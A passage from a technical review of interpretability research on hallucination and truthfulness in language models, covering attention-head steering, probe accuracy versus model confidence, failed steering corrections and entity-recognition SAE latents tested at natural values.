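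### Whether the selected heads are special

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, replicated ITI on Alpaca-7B and added the random control that the method needs. They compared editing the 16 heads with the best probes to editing 16 random sets of 16 heads, using each head's own difference of means. The selected heads improved truthfulness much more than the random sets, which often had no noticeable effect.

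This looks like good evidence that truthfulness depends on particular heads. But the same activations determine both which heads ITI selects and which direction it uses, so a head with a poor probe also gets a noisy direction. Wang and Veitch therefore let training find the best edit for each set of heads. The trained edit adds

(a · o) W b

to the residual stream. Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, W is the matrix that writes them into the stream, and b is zero except at the chosen heads. Training adjusted a and b to make truthful answers more probable relative to false ones, using 6,560 pairs from TruthfulQA.

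With these edits, random sets of heads often worked as well as the selected set, and both came close to training an edit across all the heads. Wang and Veitch then drew 24 single heads at random and found five that each worked as well alone, though none of the five had an accurate probe. The selected heads did slightly better only on multiple choice.

The trained edit can reach the residual stream through almost any head, and its strength can depend on every head in the layer even when it writes through only one. The result therefore shows that a successful edit at a head is very weak evidence that the head has a special role in truthfulness. It does not show that random heads normally carry information about truth, or that the selected heads do not.

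Probe accuracy is also a poor way to choose among heads, because so many of them separate true from false answers. When *HalluTracer* (2026) built detectors from one head per layer, randomly chosen heads did almost as well as the best ones. *RealControlBench* (2026) found an extreme case in a task that required the model to end its answer in a fixed way, rather than to be truthful. Probes on 650 heads were perfectly accurate, so a tie-break decided which 48 to edit, and ITI then succeeded on 0.0% of the tests. *REAL* (2025) improved ITI's multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA by ranking heads with a different criterion.

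Steering some accurate heads has the opposite of the intended effect. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, steered single heads in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found some whose outputs aligned well with a concept but suppressed it when steered towards it. On Gemma 3 12B, ordinary ITI left truthfulness at 0.71, the same as with no edit. Torop and colleagues then measured how steering each selected head moved the accurate heads in later layers. Reversing the edit wherever it moved those later heads towards "false" raised truthfulness to 0.82. The selected heads could therefore influence the answers, but their probes had not reliably predicted the direction.

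Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, used probe scores to make a gentler edit. They scored each head by how well it separates answers that fit a supplied context from answers that do not, then amplified its output in proportion to its score. This made language models better at telling factual answers from hallucinated ones and reduced the number of invented objects in image captions. The scores also carried over from a base model to its fine-tuned descendants, with correlations of roughly 0.77 to 0.98 when the probing data were comparable. How well a head works as a detector is therefore stable within a model family, but these results don't show whether the unedited model relies on that head.

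### Removing a head instead of steering it

Steering and amplification add something to a head's output, so they can't show what the model would do without that head. Ablation tests this more directly. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) zeroed the 64 heads in two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and averaged the results over 50 prompts. Removing any of a very small number of heads clearly reduced the model's ability to lie, while most had little effect. But a model that lies has the correct information and produces a falsehood anyway, so the heads that support lying need not play any part in hallucination.

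An ablation of truth-related heads would also need careful controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Juli Huang, 2026) compares a faulty ablation with a correct one on a word-copying task in GPT-2 small. The faulty version has a common coding mistake that zeroes part of the attention output after the model has already mixed the heads together. The five most important heads found with each method did not overlap.

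Removing the correct five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 on new examples, compared with 0.029 for random heads. The effect was not clearly specific to copying, because in a larger run the extra damage to copying over arithmetic was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). An equivalent check for heads that predict false answers would test whether removing them changes the rate of false answers more than it damages unrelated tasks.

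Of Che and Li's four claims, the head experiments firmly support association. They also support control, since editing heads can make some models more truthful, but the edits work at many different heads and often do little on newer models. No experiment has tested sufficiency for heads at their natural values. Marks and Tegmark come closest because they scaled their edits to the natural difference between true and false statements, but they edited the residual stream at several points and measured labels instead of answers. The experiments also don't establish use, because none removed the heads that ITI selects, or gave them natural values from other inputs, and then counted the model's false answers.

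## Directions that predict errors but fail to correct them

Steering attention heads made some models more truthful, but in other experiments researchers steered a model along a direction that predicted its errors and corrected few or none of them. Such an edit can fail either because the direction plays no part in causing the errors or because the edit was badly chosen.

### No corrections in seven models

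In *Before the First Token*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 52 easier questions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer, apart from case, punctuation and articles. The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream just before the answer began and at each of the first four answer tokens.

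In three of the four models with more than a billion parameters, the signal was stronger before the answer than later. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the AUROC was 0.663 before the first answer token and 0.580 at the fourth. The experimenters then steered each model along its probe's direction at one layer and one token position. They tried six strengths, and the correction rate was 0% in every model.

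According to the abstract, this "confirms that the signal is correlational". The discussion of limitations is more cautious and offers two explanations that the experiment can't distinguish. The probe may detect a by-product of the process that produces the error, or many of the answers, at only one or two tokens long, may have been too short for the edit to take effect.

The probes were also weak at ranking errors, with best scores between 0.58 and 0.73. They may have estimated the relevant direction poorly, and steering along a poor estimate could fail even if the true direction causes errors.

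### Probes compared with the model's own confidence

Roy and colleagues also compared their probes with a much simpler detector, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, adjusted for length.

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.639 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.574 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.745 |
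| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probe in the five largest models, although the paper's text describes Pythia-6.9B as the only such case. The gap for Pythia-6.9B is 0.101 in these figures but 0.157 in the abstract of the version titled *Detection Without Correction*. The abstract probably used the probe's score at the fourth answer token (0.604) instead of its best score, because subtracting 0.604 from the confidence score of 0.761 gives 0.157.

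The comparison slightly favours confidence, because confidence depends on the whole answer while the probe uses a single internal state. The probe can also raise a warning before the user sees anything. But a probe that does no better than confidence may only be detecting the uncertainty that is about to appear in the output probabilities.

Other comparisons between probes and baselines gave mixed results. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether generated programs would pass their tests. They mainly studied diffusion models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. On DiffuCoder-7B, the probe scored 0.842 and the entropy of the output probabilities scored 0.838, on only 19 problems. On Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence scored 0.703. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared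 ways to predict whether a misleading shortcut would affect a model's answers to physics questions. The probe scored 0.033 higher than a fitted entropy baseline, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.074 to +0.141. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe scored 0.81 and a text-only baseline scored 0.77 or 0.78.

The best evidence that probes add information beyond the model's output signals comes from questions about company filings. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), probes scored 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the best score based on token probabilities and 0.70 to 0.76 for a trained combination of several output signals. The probe's lead over that combination grew to between 0.07 and 0.16 on answers that the model kept repeating when sampled again. Confidence is least informative for these answers because the model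 is confident in its wrong answers too.

Probes partly detect how hard a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty, though they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. If a direction mostly tracks difficulty, then difficulty causes both the signal and the errors, and we shouldn't expect steering along that direction to correct the errors.

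### Perfect detection of invented entities

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, so a weak probe can't explain the failures the paper reports. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

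The experimenters then tried to use the signal to make the model abstain on these questions, which they call refusing. They first steered along the difference of means between the two groups, which also detected invented entities perfectly. This made the model refuse less and fabricate more, although this kind of direction had worked better for editing attention heads. Refusals also did not increase when they amplified an SAE latent that was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, or when they ablated selected neurons.

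The perfect score is less informative because the invented names were obvious, and the length of the name's input vector alone, before the model had done any computation, identified them with 83% accuracy. However, the signal reflects more than odd spelling, because one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

The other limit is that the probe's label was whether the entity was invented, not whether the model's answer was false. Errors are common when the entity is invented, but the test does not show that the probe can predict which invented entities the model will fabricate answers about. A probe can be much better at detecting a condition than at predicting the model's errors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B assess 400 patient messages and clinical cases for urgent hazards.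 A probe identified the hazards with an AUROC of 0.982, but a direction meant to separate the hazards the model caught from those it missed scored only 0.814.

### Steering with words chosen by hand

Galeone and colleagues also built directions from the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into logits. Each token has a row u in this matrix, and moving the stream along that row raises the token's logit. They chose words that typically open cautious, confident, refusing and compliant answers, and averaged their rows:

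d_detect = mean u(I, Unfortunately, There, It, This) − mean u(The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1)

d_refuse = mean u(No, cannot, doesn't, I) − mean u(The, Yes, is, It)

The angle between the two directions was about 83 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.12. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine between the difference-of-means direction and d_refuse was −0.06.

According to the paper, the detecting direction, d_detect, "barely steers behavior", but the paper's own results are less clear. Adding d_detect at six late layers cut fabrication on 100 invented entities from about 70% to about 40%, without causing a refusal on any of 50 real ones. However, d_detect directly raises the logits of words like "Unfortunately", so its effect this close to the output is weak evidence about the internal signal that the probe found.

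The experimenters next rotated d_detect towards refusal by an angle θ:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d⊥

The vector d⊥ is the part of d_refuse perpendicular to d_detect, rescaled to length 1. Rotating d_detect 15 degrees toward d_refuse gives a new direction, 0.97 d_detect + 0.26 d⊥. On new questions, this direction raised refusals from 12 to 22 out of 30 for obviously invented entities, and from 4 to 18 out of 30 for subtler inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities.

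This is good evidence that an edit can control refusal in Gemma 2 2B. But there is little evidence that the rotation helped, because the experimenters did not test the unrotated direction on the new questions. In their pilot on 20 invented entities, the model refused to answer about 12 without an edit, 17 with the unrotated direction, 18 with the 15-degree rotation and 16 with the largest rotation, 90 degrees. The differences between angles could easily be chance.

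Steering did work, by contrast, on JSON formatting. When asked for JSON, a common data format, Gemma always wrapped it in the three backticks that mark a block of code. The experimenters took the row for an opening brace minus the row for three backticks. This direction predicted whether the model would add the backticks, and steering along it removed them from every answer. None of 100 random directions did the same. But the model was choosing between two particular tokens, which also define the direction. A wrong answer to a factual question has no such fixed alternative, since the right token is "Canberra" for one question and "Sidney" for another.

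### Why many perpendicular directions can detect

A model's state can represent the same distinction in many places. Suppose that an invented entity raises each of 20 numbers in the residual stream by 3, and that each number also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Detector A adds up the first ten numbers and detector B adds up the last ten. Each detector's total averages 30 higher for invented entities than for real ones, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, within each group. Both detectors therefore have an AUROC of 1.000 to three decimal places, although they share no numbers and their directions are perpendicular.

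If later layers use only the last ten numbers to decide whether to refuse, steering along B changes whether the model refuses, but steering along A does not. The detectors' accuracy doesn't show which direction has this effect. In Gemma, too, d_detect and the difference-of-means direction both detected invented entities almost perfectly, though the cosine between them was only 0.11.

A small cosine similarity between a detecting direction and a steering direction may only mean that the researcher picked a different detecting direction from the one the model uses, so it doesn't show that the model fails to use what it detects.

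The value of 0.12 may also come largely from the choice of words. The lists for d_detect and d_refuse both add "I" and both subtract "The", while "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. Any component that all the rows share cancels in the subtraction. If what remains of each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, the overlap in the lists alone gives

cosine = [(1 + 1 − 1) / (5 × 4)] / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) = 0.05 / 0.447 ≈ 0.11

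Real rows are not exactly perpendicular, so this estimate is rough. But Galeone and colleagues used the same lists for every model, which could explain why the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, and why instruction tuning barely changed it in Gemma (0.1197 before and 0.1200 after). They read this stability as a sign that pretraining keeps detection and action apart, but that conclusion seems premature.

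Galeone and colleagues reject the cosine as a test of whether a behaviour can be steered. In the JSON case, they independently built a second direction from the difference in activations, and it was nearly perpendicular to the one that removed the backticks, even though the behaviour was easy to steer. Llama-3.2-1B also had a small cosine, 0.20, but by default it refused to answer questions about every invented entity and still answered questions about real ones, so some signal that distinguishes the two must reach its output.

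One proposed test is whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The JSON direction did so almost perfectly, while d_refuse separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This test is more informative than the angle between directions, but researchers can use it only after they have found a working edit.

Steering directions are not unique either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show this with a linear approximation. Let J be the matrix that describes how the logits respond to small changes at one layer. Adding αv to the stream changes the logits by about αJv. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

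J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the two edits have the same effect on the output, however different their directions. The argument is sound where such vectors exist, but the accompanying experiments are less convincing. For five traits in two models, pairs of steering vectors with cosines from −0.54 to +0.32 had similar effects on the text. Two vectors that point in partly opposite directions would also have similar effects if neither did much.

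### When a failed edit is evidence against a cause

A failed correction counts against a causal role only if the edit could have worked on a causal feature. Roy and colleagues edited one layer at one position, while Galeone and colleagues edited six layers throughout the answer. Editing the right layer may still fail if the model spreads the information over many directions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that steering changed a video model's represented direction of motion only when the edit acted on dozens of perpendicular probe directions together. Later layers may also undo an edit. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes a model that rebuilt a hallucination signal within two or three steps of its removal.

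Steering strength can also change the result. Basu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards its average state on the hazards it had caught. At a strength of 1, this corrected 5 of the 79 hazards it had missed but lost 5 of the 65 it had caught, for no net benefit. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 and lost 4. They did not test a random direction at 10, but at 5 a random direction did more harm than good. Useful strengths also differ between models. Galeone and colleagues needed 15 for Gemma 2 2B, 5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1, with the sign reversed, for Llama-3.2-1B.

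A positive control, in which the researcher runs an edit already known to work through the same code, would help to rule out such problems by showing that the code can change the output. Roy and colleagues report no such control and count only corrections, so their 0% could mean that steering replaced wrong answers with other wrong answers or that it changed nothing. For comparison, a random direction at a strength of 1 corrected 7 of the 79 missed hazards in Basu and colleagues' experiment. That task had only two outcomes, so corrections by luck were much more likely than in trivia, but Roy and colleagues' rate of exactly zero at every strength is still a reason to check that the edit reached the output.

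The scoring may also have required outputs that steering could not produce. To correct a trivia answer, the model must write a particular name, and one direction shared by all questions cannot supply a different name for each. It also could not help where the model had never learned the answer. If steering had made the model answer "I don't know", the exact-match score would have counted that as a failure, even though the false answer was gone.

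An experiment that counts only corrections can miss the causal effect of a direction that makes outputs worse. Miglani and colleagues steered DiffuCoder-7B along the direction that separated passing programs from failing ones. Without steering, 43.3% of programs passed their tests. Steering towards "pass" lowered the rate to 38.8%, and steering towards "fail" lowered it to 29.8%. Random directions of the same length had much less effect, leaving the rate at 42.9% on average.

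The best-controlled failure is in Ming Liu's *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026). Liu studied medical multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning, so missing knowledge was not the main obstacle. None of 29 steering settings reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions, although steering changed between 38% and 56% of answers in the runs that Liu examined in detail. A positive control that steered towards refusal had a modest effect, raising refusals from 4 to 9 out of 50.

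Erasing the direction from one layer lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions raised it by an average of 0.3. A variant of the erasure that adjusts for unrelated variation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. The direction therefore seems to overlap with something the model needs to answer correctly, even though steering along it produced no net correction. A small network trained on the same labels to edit each state differently raised accuracy by 2.8 points. This suggests that steering failed at least partly because it added the same vector to every state.

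How much a failed steering experiment should change our minds depends on how often it would miss a real cause. Suppose a direction starts with a 50% chance of being a cause, and steering never works on a direction that isn't one. A failure then lowers that chance to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%, if the experiment would miss a real cause 80% of the time, and to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, if it would miss one 20% of the time. The trivia experiment looks closer to the 80% case, because it edited one place and had no positive control.

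Even a well-run steering experiment tests only whether a direction can control the model's output, so showing that the model doesn't use the direction requires a removal or rescue test. In one small removal test, Galeone and colleagues deleted the component of Gemma's residual stream along the detecting direction, and the model was still about as likely to begin its answer with "Nor", the first piece of "Norlandia". They describe this result for the output mapping, after earlier layers could already have used the signal, and they measured the probability of one token, not the rate of false answers.

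## Entity-recognition latents: steering compared with natural use

Galeone and colleagues could not make Gemma 2 2B refuse by amplifying an SAE latent that was active on invented entities. Two years earlier, however, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found two latents in the same model, one for entities it recognises and one for entities it does not (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). Steering with these latents could make the model abstain or hallucinate. Che and Li later tested the same two latents at natural values, which allows a rare direct comparison between steering and natural use.

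### Finding the two latents

Ferrando and colleagues collected thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked the base version of Gemma 2 2B to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. Some labels will be wrong, because a model can get the country right by chance for a city that was not in its training data, or can have learned a lot about a film but not the facts tested.

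They then checked every SAE latent in every layer at the last token of each entity's name. For each type of entity, a latent's separation score is the share of known entities on which it is active minus the share of unknown ones:

s = f(known) − f(unknown)

A latent's score for an entity type is the fraction of known entities it is active on minus the fraction of unknown ones, so a latent that is active on 70% of known films and 10% of unknown films scores 0.6 for films. To find general latents, the search ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types. For example, a latent that scores 0.9 for players, 0.8 for films, 0.7 for cities and 0.1 for songs ranks below one that scores between 0.4 and 0.5 for all four. The search also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top-ranked latent was the known-entity latent, and the same search with the subtraction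 reversed gave the unknown-entity latent.

The known-entity latent is active on "12 Angry Men" and the unknown-entity latent on "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the known-entity latent was active on 6% and the unknown-entity latent on 53%.

Unfamiliar names are also unlikely sequences of tokens, so the latents might only track how predictable the text is. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found negligible correlations between the latents' activations and the probability of each token. This does not rule out the explanation, because each latent is active on only about one token in 200. The correlation across all tokens could therefore be tiny even if the unknown-entity latent responded only to surprising names. The tokens that activated that latent did tend to have lower probabilities.

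### Steering the model and removing the direction

The SAEs came from the base model, but the main experiment used the instruction-tuned version, which had been trained to decline some questions it could not answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. They added the unknown-entity latent's direction, scaled to about twice the norm of the residual stream, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The model abstained on nearly every question. Steering with the known-entity latent made abstention slightly less common, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity latent did not reduce abstention.

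The edit's effects are also rather erratic. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unedited model answered Berlin. The edited model abstained at strengths from 200 to 400. At 500, within the experimenters' chosen range of 400 to 550, it called him a professional soccer player, although all the players in the dataset play basketball.

To see what the model does without the signal, Ferrando and colleagues used weight orthogonalisation, which changes the model's weights so that no component can write along the latent's direction. If a component would have added the vector w to the stream, the edited component adds

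w′ = w − (w · d) d

where d is the direction, scaled to length 1. The edited model abstained much less often. This is better evidence of use than steering is, but the edit removes a direction and not a latent. Any other feature whose direction overlaps with d also loses part of its output, at every token and in every layer. A random control would help to show how much of the effect was specific to d, but they report one only for steering.

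They also found a way the latents could affect answers. Some attention heads in the later layers move facts from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promotes the tokens "Clippers" and "Raptors", the names of two of his teams. These heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention to known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent increased their attention to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the reduction was statistically significant against nine of ten random latents and the increase against all ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the reduction was significant against only one of ten, although the runner-up latent did better.

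Ferrando and colleagues also searched for latents that predict errors instead of unfamiliar names. They took questions that Gemma 2B, an earlier model, had answered correctly or incorrectly, and looked for latents whose activity just before the answer differed most between the two groups. The best one predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. They did not report steering or removing it, so the evidence shows only an association. The latent could plausibly be a source of caution, because on ordinary text it is active in passages about unknown causes and undisclosed details.

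### Known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model to reply that it lacks the information. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which inhibit that group and allow the model to answer. For example, the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

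When the experimenters activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model said fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. Inhibiting the "can't answer" features had the same effect. On the Jordan question, inhibiting the known-answer features sometimes led the model to express uncertainty, but activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it decline to answer. The edits that worked had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activations, which is also the main weakness of the steering results in Gemma.

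According to Anthropic, some natural hallucinations may arise because the known-entity features activate when the model recognises a person's name but has no other information about them. This wrongly suppresses the default refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. For example, Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous computer-vision paper that he did not write. Some known-entity features were weakly active on that question, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline. This is better evidence about hallucination than the Batkin experiment, because the model produced the false answer without any edit. But it concerns only one question, and making the model decline again required a strong intervention.

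### The same latents at natural values

Che and Li first confirmed the published results. On 800 entities held out from the search, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent did so with 0.745. They then repeated the steering at a strength of 400 on 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstention rose from 33.0% to 79.0%, and by at least 42 percentage points for every entity type. The original scoring method, which counts abstentions by searching for stock phrases, would have given 92.3% with steering, so much of the difference from the earlier "nearly all" comes from scoring.

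They then calculated how much this edit raises the latent's score. An SAE latent reads the residual stream with one vector and writes to it with another. For the unknown-entity latent, the dot product of the two is about 0.28, so adding 400 times the writing vector raises the score by about 113. The published edit therefore takes the score from its median of 4.8 on unknown entities to about 118, compared with a high of 31.7 on 400 new questions.

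On those 400 questions, Che and Li set the latent to chosen values only at the last token of the entity's name. The natural target was roughly the 95th percentile of the latent's unedited values.

| Condition | Latent's value | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.8 (median) | 37.0% |
| Natural target | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Far beyond the natural range | 117.8 | 49.0% |

The natural value changed abstention by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The extreme value raised it by 12 points.

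The latent may affect abstention in the same way at natural and extreme values, with natural values too small to have much effect. Raising it from the median to the natural target, an increase of about 10.7 units, added 1.5 points of abstention, or 0.14 points per unit. Raising it from the median to the extreme value, an increase of 113 units, added 12 points, or 0.11 per unit. Given the uncertainty in the smaller effect, a straight line fits both results, so they can be explained without a separate pathway that only the extreme value activates.

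The number of edited tokens also matters. The extreme value added 12 points at one token, while the published steering, which takes the latent to about the same value there but also edits the tokens after it, added 46. Che and Li did not test natural values at all of those tokens together, so these values could still have a modest effect spread over several tokens. The attention experiments of Ferrando and colleagues give this some indirect support, because they used a strength of only 100 in the Gemma models. By Che and Li's calibration, that would add about 28 units, which is near the top of the natural range. The latent may therefore influence attention at values the model sometimes reaches, even if that influence rarely decides whether the model abstains.

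### Copying one latent between questions

The known-entity latent did no better when Che and Li varied only the name in a question. They took 500 entities with a common name and a rare alias, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also known as BFP4F. Using the common name raised both accuracy, by 11.2 points, and the latent's value. Copying the whole residual stream at that token from the common-name question into the rare-name question raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. The residual stream at that token therefore contains whatever helps the model recall the facts, but this latent does not carry it. Because the test measured accuracy, it does not rule out that the latent affects whether the model tries to answer.

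To test abstention, Che and Li matched 148 pairs of known and unknown entities. Gemma abstained on 58% of the unknown ones and 30% of the known ones. They measured how much of this natural difference each latent could produce or remove, and ran the same tests on several other features for comparison. The table shows the results as fractions of the natural difference, with 95% intervals in brackets.

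| Feature and model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
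| 147 verb-agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

None of the four effects for the single latents is clearly different from zero, but they are not clearly negligible either. Removing the known-entity latent's value made the model answer 13 questions it had declined and decline 5 it had answered, a net change of 8 in 148. The intervals rule out either latent accounting for most of the difference at that token, but the known-entity latent could account for up to 39% of it.

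The dose experiment gives a second reason to expect the unknown-entity latent to have a small effect. The latent's value was only 4.6 units higher on unknown entities than on the known entities paired with them. At 0.11 to 0.14 points per unit, that would change abstention by about half a point, while the natural difference in abstention was almost 28 points.

### Checks that the tests can find an effect

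These small effects would mean little if the tests could not detect a feature that the model does use. The high scores of the verb-agreement latents suggest that they can, and Che and Li measured those scores on nouns they had not used to select the latents. Random sets of latents, matched for number and activation frequency, changed the score by at most 0.65 logits, out of a natural difference of 7.32.

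Che and Li ran a check closer to abstention. They built a refusal direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told Gemma to answer or to refuse. Setting the activation along that direction to its average on the refusal prompts, at one token in one layer, raised refusals by 29 points. So an edit within the natural range can change whether Gemma answers.

A removal test can also understate a feature's role. Removing this direction's refusing value at that one token lowered refusals by only 6 points, but ablating the direction at every token and layer lowered them by 45 points. Ferrando and colleagues' weight orthogonalisation resembles the broader edit, which may be why it reduced abstention so much when removing the latent's value at one token had little effect. The two findings are compatible if the direction matters mainly at other tokens, or if other features also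 write to it.

### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

The SAE might also have split one signal among many latents, so that a single latent carries little of it. Che and Li tested this with the difference of means between known and unknown entities, a direction that can combine the contributions of many latents.

In Llama, copying this direction's value from an unknown entity into questions about known ones raised abstentions from 120 to 280 out of 400, reproducing most of the natural difference. Removing the value from questions about unknown entities lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287. In Gemma, removal had the larger effect. Copying the value in raised abstentions from 45 to 56 out of 148, while removing it lowered them from 86 to 61.

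The results are roughly what we would expect if any one of several signals were enough to make Llama abstain, while Gemma needed several together. The rescue results fit this explanation in Gemma but less well in Llama. If one signal were enough in Llama, restoring it after an earlier edit should have recovered most of the lost abstentions, but it recovered only 13 of 50. Che and Li suggest that later components may have compensated for some edits, which would make both the removal and rescue figures too low.

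The directions have larger effects than the latents, which suggests that the model represents familiarity in a form that affects its answers. These effects don't support the idea that both models use the same mechanism.

### Ablating 200 latents in a larger model

Editing many latents at once can have large effects, but not necessarily the ones a developer wants. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search for entity latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a linear probe, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in that test. Steering with this latent did not improve the model's choice of when to refuse.

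Ablating the top 200 latents together, about 0.3% of the total, had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than ablating random sets of the same size. It also made answers about known entities less accurate. When Vicentino had a language model check them, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%. Without that check, an effect this large would usually count as good evidence of a mechanism for calibrated refusal.

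Responses that were neither correct nor wrong fell from 30% to 23%. The 15-point rise in wrong answers therefore matches an 8-point fall in correct answers and a 7-point fall in these other responses. Vicentino concludes that the edit identified a circuit that induces hallucination. A more cautious reading is that these latents carry information the model needs to answer correctly, and that the model guesses when this information is deleted. The result is also hard to generalise because the model was already wrong about most of the supposedly known entities before the edit.

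### Recognising a name and knowing the facts

Even if a model used familiarity to decide whether to answer, familiarity would be an unreliable guide to whether the answer was true. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and correctness separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions covered well-known, obscure and invented people and places. Simple measures of how concentrated the models' neuron activity was, taken before they answered, separated well-known names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. They separated well-known names from obscure real ones about as well, so the odd look of invented names does not explain the result.

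Factual accuracy improved greatly with model size, while recognition was already close to perfect at 1.5 billion parameters. Asked about 42 famous athletes, the four models answered fully correctly on 0, 2, 10 and 19 of them, from smallest to largest. This strict scoring required five correct answers out of five and also penalised some answers that a length limit had cut short. A more lenient standard raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33, which still increased with model size. In a typical error, a model correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won.

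The models also hardly ever refused or hedged when they didn't recognize a name. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, including obscure and invented ones, two were refusals and one was hedged. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found the same in three larger models, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B. Probes separated real names from invented ones in all three, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93, yet none of the models refused in 1,600 answers. A detector built on familiarity would work in these models, even though unfamiliarity never led them to abstain. Familiarity might still affect how well they recall facts.

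Familiarity also comes in degrees. In Bielik-11B, the probe's score rose with the number of visits to an entity's Wikipedia page, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The share of correct answers also rose, from 6% for the least visited tenth of entities to 68% for the most visited tenth. Popularity probably contributes to both trends, but the score still helped predict errors after controlling for popularity and entity type.

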